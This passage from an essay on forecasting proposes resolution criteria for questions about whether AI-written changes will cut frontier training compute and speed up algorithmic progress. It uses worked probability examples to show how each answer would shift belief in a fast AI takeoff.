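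"Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI train its most capable model with an AI-written change that cuts the training compute needed by at least 10%, in a run that starts between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028?"

The resolution criteria would be:

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effect | The change cuts training compute by at least 10% for the same results on a fixed set of tests, in pairs of runs that differ only in that change | Excludes gains as small as AlphaEvolve's 1% |
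| Baseline | The best method the company had when the AI started work | Prevents comparisons with outdated code |
| Human involvement | People may set a broad goal, supply chips, and accept or reject the result. They may not choose which part to improve, suggest the method or edit the code | Excludes AI that only carries out a person's idea |
| Next model | The company uses the change in the main training run of a model that scores higher on the Epoch index than all its earlier ones | Excludes side projects and unrelated products |
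| Source | METR decides after seeing the company's records. If METR can't, the UK's AI Security Institute does | Prevents a company from judging itself |
| Deadline for evidence | 31 December 2029 | Allows for late disclosure |
| If the company publishes nothing | The evaluator may answer yes or no without details. If no evaluator had access, the question is void | Prevents silence from counting as a no |

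The 10% minimum is a compromise. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a 10% saving equals about six weeks of ordinary progress, while AlphaEvolve's 1% saving equals four days. A much higher minimum might exclude almost any single discovery.

The rule excludes small gains, even when they add up to a large one. A hundred separate savings of 0.5% would cut training compute by 39%, but the question would still resolve to no. Counting all AI-written changes together would avoid this, but the company would then have to train a comparison model without any of them, which is hardly possible if AI writes most of its code.

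The rule on human involvement does more than any other to keep the answer uncertain. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant, and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish's summary was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If the question allowed engineers to suggest the method, it might resolve yes almost immediately. The company would need to keep the instructions it gave its agents so the evaluator could check who suggested the method.

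The paired runs can be much smaller than the real one, as long as the company repeats them at several sizes. The company should also let the evaluator choose the tests after the AI has finished, so that neither the AI nor the company can tune the change to them.

Allowing a year for evidence to emerge matches Google's delay in disclosing AlphaEvolve's work, but a company might never publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the event has a 60% chance of happening in a fast takeoff and a 30% chance in a gradual one. Suppose also that companies become more secretive when progress is fast, so that if the event happened, they would reveal it 30% of the time in a fast takeoff and 60% of the time in a gradual one.

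The chance of a public yes is then 18% in both cases, so a question with a likelihood ratio of 2 has become uninformative solely because of what companies choose to publish. Voiding the question when a company is silent protects forecasters from an unfair score, but it does not restore the lost information. Only an evaluator who will report the answer in either case can restore it, so the companies should agree to the evaluator's access before the question opens.

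### A companion question about the interval

One AI-written change, however large, cannot show that progress is feeding on itself. A second question would therefore start from the day the qualifying training run begins:

"If the first question resolves yes, will the same company's algorithmic efficiency then double three times in at most half the time its previous three doublings took?"

Three doublings make an eightfold gain, which is larger than most measurement errors. If each of the last three doublings took nine months, the company would have half as long, 13.5 months, for the next three. Doublings that took six, four and three months would meet the deadline, with a total of 13 months.

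Published estimates of efficiency growth differ so widely that any fixed number of months would be too easy on some and too hard on others. Comparing the company with its own recent past avoids this problem and also separates acceleration from progress that is merely fast. If a company's last three doublings took four and a half months each and the next three take just as long, the question resolves no, even though the company's pace is already twice the historical one.

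The company's research budget, again excluding computing power for AI agents, should grow no faster than it did during the earlier doublings. The evaluator should measure efficiency in both periods by running the same tests on finished models.

The question also needs a rule for safety pauses, because OpenAI announced another a few weeks after its August pause, according to InfoCom. Time spent in a pause should be excluded only if the company tells the evaluator when the pause begins. Otherwise, the company could later blame any slow month on a pause.

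If the qualifying run starts at the end of 2028, the answer might not come until early 2030. The wait is shorter when the doublings are faster, which is also when an early answer matters most. If the three doublings took three months, two months and one month, the evaluator could answer after six months and issue a warning after the first doubling.

### What each answer would change

Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff. She gives the first question an 80% chance of resolving yes if takeoff is fast. She still gives it a 50% chance if takeoff is gradual, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to make useful discoveries. If the first question resolves yes, she gives the companion question a 50% chance of resolving yes in a fast takeoff and a 5% chance in a gradual one.

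| Answers | Belief in fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| None yet | 30% |
| First question no | 15% |
| First question yes, companion still open | 41% |
| First question yes, companion no | 27% |
| First question yes, companion yes | 87% |

A yes to the first question would be little more than a reason to watch that company more closely. She would halve her belief if the answer were no, because AI that could not find one 10% saving in two years is probably not about to take over AI research.

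The companion question provides most of the information. A yes would nearly settle the matter for this forecaster, although she should still check whether the gains extend beyond skills that a program can score. If the answer is no, her probability should end slightly below where it started, because AI would have improved its own successor, as Good predicted, but the next improvements would not have come much faster.

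If the first question is void, she should change her belief only as much as the reason for the missing evidence warrants. A company that never agreed to an evaluation reveals little by staying silent. If it agreed and then withdrew access partway through a training run, she should ask what changed.
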